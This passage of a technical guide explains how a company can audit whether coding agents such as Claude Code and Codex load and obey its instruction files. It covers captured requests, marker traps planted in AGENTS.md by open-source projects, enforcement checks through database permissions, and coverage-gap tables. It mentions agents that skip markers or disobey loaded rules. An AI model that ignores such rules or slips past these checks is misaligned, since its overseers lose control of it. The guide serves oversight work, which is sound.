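A captured request is the strongest evidence that a rule reached the model. One request shows whether the cents rule was there at that moment and whether its last sentence was cut off. A company whose agents already reach the model through its own gateway can record requests there, but the recording won't include text that the model maker's server adds later, such as Codex's system message.

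Setting up a gateway just for the audit can also change the result. Claude Code doesn't fetch managed settings from claude.ai when it sends requests to a custom address, so the audited session could lack a ban that ordinary sessions have. The recordings will contain any customer data the agent read, so the company has to protect them too.

Asking the agent to recite its instructions is quick. OpenAI's examples include asking Codex to list its instruction sources, and Anthropic recommends a similar question for Claude Code versions before 2.1.280. The answer is weaker evidence than a log because the model may open an instruction file to reply, repeat a rule from earlier in the conversation, or leave one out. An auditor who uses this method should check that the agent made no tool calls before it answered.

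### Marker tests

A marker test puts a harmless, distinctive instruction in a file and checks for its effect. The comment in McMillan's experiment was a marker, and so was the made-up code word that Szypowicz used to find the telemetry problem.

In September 2026, two large Linux projects put markers in their AGENTS.md files to catch AI contributions that no person had reviewed. Churchill (2026) describes both in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, drawing on the projects' repository files and press reports. NetworkManager, which handles network connections, tells any bot that writes a commit message, a review reply or other communication to include the word "biblioklept". The word, which means a book thief, would almost never appear there otherwise, so an automated check can search for it.

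The other project is systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems. Its file tells agents to add a note at the top of the README when they change source code. The note asks the contributor to delete it by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the change. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) confirms that the final release on 22 September included the note.

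If the note is still there, an agent probably received the instruction and followed it, and the contributor probably didn't review the change. A missing marker has many possible explanations:

- No agent worked on the change.
- The agent's harness didn't load AGENTS.md, perhaps because it was an old version or the contributor had a private CLAUDE.local.md.
- The agent received the instruction and ignored it.
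- The contributor deleted the note, as systemd asks, or wrote the NetworkManager commit message personally.

McMillan's agents often left out the marker even with the rule in their context, so Churchill goes too far in arguing that the trap works because an agent reliably follows the instruction file.

An auditor therefore needs to know how often the marker appears when the file has definitely loaded. Suppose it appears in 80% of such sessions. If the file is loading, the chance that three independent sessions all lack the marker is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so three misses are good evidence of a gap. If the marker appears in only 30% of such sessions, three misses would occur 34% of the time (0.7³) even with the file loading, so they are weak evidence.

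A few precautions make the test more reliable:

- Give each file its own marker, so that the output shows which file loaded.
- Put the marker at the end of the file, which Codex cuts first.
- Keep it out of HTML comments, because Claude Code removes most of them before it loads a CLAUDE.md.
- Create the test file from the shell. If the agent writes the file, the marker is in its context already.
- Check the log for other routes. The agent may have opened the file itself or copied the marker from an old commit message.

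### Testing behaviour and enforcement

Once the rules have loaded, the company can run the adherence experiment described earlier. The test should control everything else that reaches the agent. Xu and Wu gave each run a fresh copy of the project and a dedicated configuration folder. They also turned off Claude Code's automatic updates and memory notes, and cleared environment variables that might change the agents' settings. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), the prompt contained only a bug report, so the instruction files could reach the agent only through Claude Code's own loading. If testers mention cents in the prompt, they can't tell whether the payments file works.

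A clean set-up removes the private notes, exclusions and old versions that cause gaps on real machines. The company should therefore test adherence in a clean environment but also measure loading on ordinary laptops.

To test enforcement, an auditor has to attempt the forbidden action and check whether it fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what can happen next. For the migration rule, the auditor can log in with the agents' database account and try a harmless change to an empty table on the production server. If the change succeeds, the company has no enforcement there, even if its written policy forbids the change.

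### Three rules in six session types

This example is illustrative, and so are its counts. The company has the migration and customer-data rules in its top-level CLAUDE.md and the cents rule in services/payments/CLAUDE.md. Nothing outside the model enforces any of them yet. The company uses six types of session:

- Root: Claude Code, started interactively at the top of the repository
- Payments: Claude Code, started interactively in services/payments
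- Compacted: a root session just after compaction
- Research: a subagent that can read files and search the web but has no shell or editing tools, with instruction files turned off
- Script: an overnight job that updates the payments code in bare mode
- Codex: started at the top of the repository, with network access turned on in its sandbox so that it can download packages

The auditor marks a cell "loaded" only if the rule is sure to be in the context before the agent could first break it. The cents rule fails this test in a root session because it may load only after the agent has written some payments code. A cell is marked "enforced" if a check outside the model stops the violation. A cell marked "neither" is a coverage gap.

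| Rule | Root | Payments | Compacted | Research | Script | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded | Not applicable | Neither | Neither |
| Cents | Neither | Loaded | Neither | Not applicable | Neither | Neither |
| Customer data | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Two of the 18 cells don't apply, because the research subagent can't run a migration or write code. Of the other 16, seven are loaded and nine are gaps. All three Codex cells are gaps because Codex doesn't look for CLAUDE.md by default. The research subagent can still put a customer's name into a web search.

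The company then gives all its agents a database account that can't migrate production, and removes production passwords from the machines they run on. This closes the two migration gaps. It also adds a line about integer cents to the top-level CLAUDE.md and lists CLAUDE.md as a fallback name in Codex's configuration on every machine. This closes three gaps for the integer-cents rule and Codex's gap for the customer-data rule.

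| Rule | Root | Payments | Compacted | Research | Script | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Both | Both | Both | Not applicable | Enforced | Both |
| Cents | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded | Not applicable | Neither | Loaded |
| Customer data | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded | Neither | Neither | Loaded |

| Number of cells | At the start | After the database change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
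| Both | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Enforced only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loaded only | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither (gaps) | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number of gaps is useful for tracking progress but is a poor measure of risk. The database change closed only two gaps, and would have closed only one if the company had made the other change first. But it also protects live data in the three Claude Code sessions that already had the rule, because an agent there could have disobeyed the rule.

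A "loaded" cell can also be inadequate. Four customer-data cells contain only a written instruction, and nobody can take back a message that has left the company. The company should work on those cells before the overnight script, where only cents are at stake.

Three gaps remain. The company can pass both missing rules to the script with `--append-system-prompt`. For the research subagent, it can write the customer-data rule into the subagent's own prompt or, better, remove web search when the task involves customer records. If the company decides to leave the script without the cents rule, it should record who accepted the gap, why, and what would prompt a new review, such as the script starting to edit refund code.

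Cells marked "not applicable" need the same care. As soon as somebody gives the research subagent a shell, its migration cell becomes applicable. The database account would block a migration, but the subagent wouldn't have the written rule.

### Who looks after the rules

An instruction file can have an author but nobody who keeps it current. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied AI configuration in private repositories from 27 companies. An average of 3.4 people had contributed to the AI files in repositories with named agents, reusable commands or skills, compared with between 1.0 and 1.5 in simpler set-ups. In many projects, therefore, one person's departure could leave nobody who knows why a rule is there.

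Assigning an owner to each rule makes more sense than assigning one to each file, because the migration rule now depends on a line of text, a database account and the release system. In Claude Code, the owner's name and the last review date can go in an HTML comment, which takes up no context space when the file loads.

The owner also needs a policy for adding rules. An early 2026 version of systemd's AGENTS.md tells contributors to add an instruction only after seeing an agent get that point wrong. This policy keeps the file short and suits coding conventions such as the cents rule. It's a bad policy for the migration rule, since the first mistake could destroy live data.

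*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners who said they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition. As these prohibitions accumulate, they can contradict each other.

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has included `/doctor prompt-audit`, a command that has the model look for contradictions, references to missing files or commands, and instructions written for older models. It checks instruction files, skills, commands and subagent definitions, and edits nothing until the user agrees. The results are a model's judgment, so a clean report doesn't prove that the files are consistent. By default, the command also skips Codex's configuration and the database's permissions, so a person has to compare those with the written rules.

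Some contradictions come from the harness. Claude Code adds its own guidance on commits and pull requests, and Anthropic advises companies with different rules to turn off the built-in guidance.

### How many instruction files are out of date?

Xu and Wu cite two figures on neglected files. The first, from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, is that 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed. This figure needs some qualification. Only 217 of the study's 441 repositories had any AI files that passed its checks, and those files included tool settings and agent definitions as well as written rules. The study also covered only January 2025 to February 2026, so some files were just weeks old when it ended.

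An unchanged file isn't necessarily outdated. "Never run a migration against the production database" could stay correct for ten years.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories that suggests the opposite. About a quarter of the repositories had agent instructions, and developers had later edited four in five of those sets. Public projects with many users may get more upkeep than private company code. The census also counts sets of instructions rather than individual files, so a project with five files counts as edited if somebody edits one, even if the other four have never changed.

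The second figure, 23.0%, is the share of repositories whose instruction files referred to code that no longer existed. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing checker for outdated documentation on 356 public repositories. The checker extracts the names of functions, files and other code from an instruction file. It flags a name as stale if the name appeared in the code when the instruction file was first committed but is missing from the current code.

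The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%), spread over 82 repositories, most of which had only one or two flagged references. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were outdated, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. That suggests the true share of repositories with outdated references is below 23%, but the checker also missed any reference added in a later edit. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the figure as a sign that the method works, not as a precise rate.

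The method needs only Git's search command and can run automatically on every change. If the company renamed services/payments to services/billing, the method could flag the line about cents in the top-level file, because that line would still name the old folder. It couldn't detect a change in how the team stores money.

That second kind of error can do more harm. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study in which an outdated rule specified floating-point amounts and agents followed it, although the existing code used integer cents. Even OpenAI's repository for its own agent, Codex, had an AGENTS.md file that for 24 days included an instruction to update a deleted document.

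The best place to correct a rule is in the same change that makes it wrong. When a change renames a folder, replaces a library or alters a convention, a reviewer can ask which instruction files mention the old name, library or convention.

### When a new version changes the answer

An audit can go out of date even if nobody at the company touches a rule. Anthropic's documentation records these changes to how Claude Code loaded instructions during 2026:

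| Version | What changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.211 | Excluding project settings also excludes rules that load on demand | Scripts with project files turned off |
| 2.1.239 | A pattern that excludes a linked rules file can match the link or its target | Machines with exclusions |
| 2.1.277 | Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly | Repositories that have an AGENTS.md |
| 2.1.280 | `/context` and `/memory` list an AGENTS.md that loaded directly | Earlier results from those commands |
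| 2.1.281 | AGENTS.md also loads on Amazon Bedrock and with telemetry off | Sessions of those two kinds |
| 2.1.285 | The setting that controls AGENTS.md has a new identifier, which older versions ignore | Teams with a mixture of versions |
| 2.1.309 | The agent receives only the start of a very long file that loads on demand | Long files in subfolders |

The first of these fixed a bug, but the fix could have opened a gap. Suppose the company had kept the cents rule in a path-scoped rules file and excluded project settings from a script. Before version 2.1.211, the rule would have loaded anyway when the agent opened a payments file, so an auditor would have marked that cell "loaded". After the upgrade, the rule would no longer have loaded for the script.

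Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.277 in September to 2.1.322 by 12 November, when Soldani checked the handbook against that version. The company can't repeat thousands of behaviour tests for 45 version numbers in about two months, but it can keep its machines on one version and upgrade on a schedule, perhaps monthly. Before each upgrade, an automated job starts one session for each type on the list and compares the loading logs and markers with the previous results. The job also attempts a forbidden migration with the agents' database account.

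If the results match, the company can upgrade and rerun a small sample of behaviour tests. It needs to run the full set only for a new model. Cloud sessions may run a version the company doesn't choose, so the job should check those more often and record the version each time.
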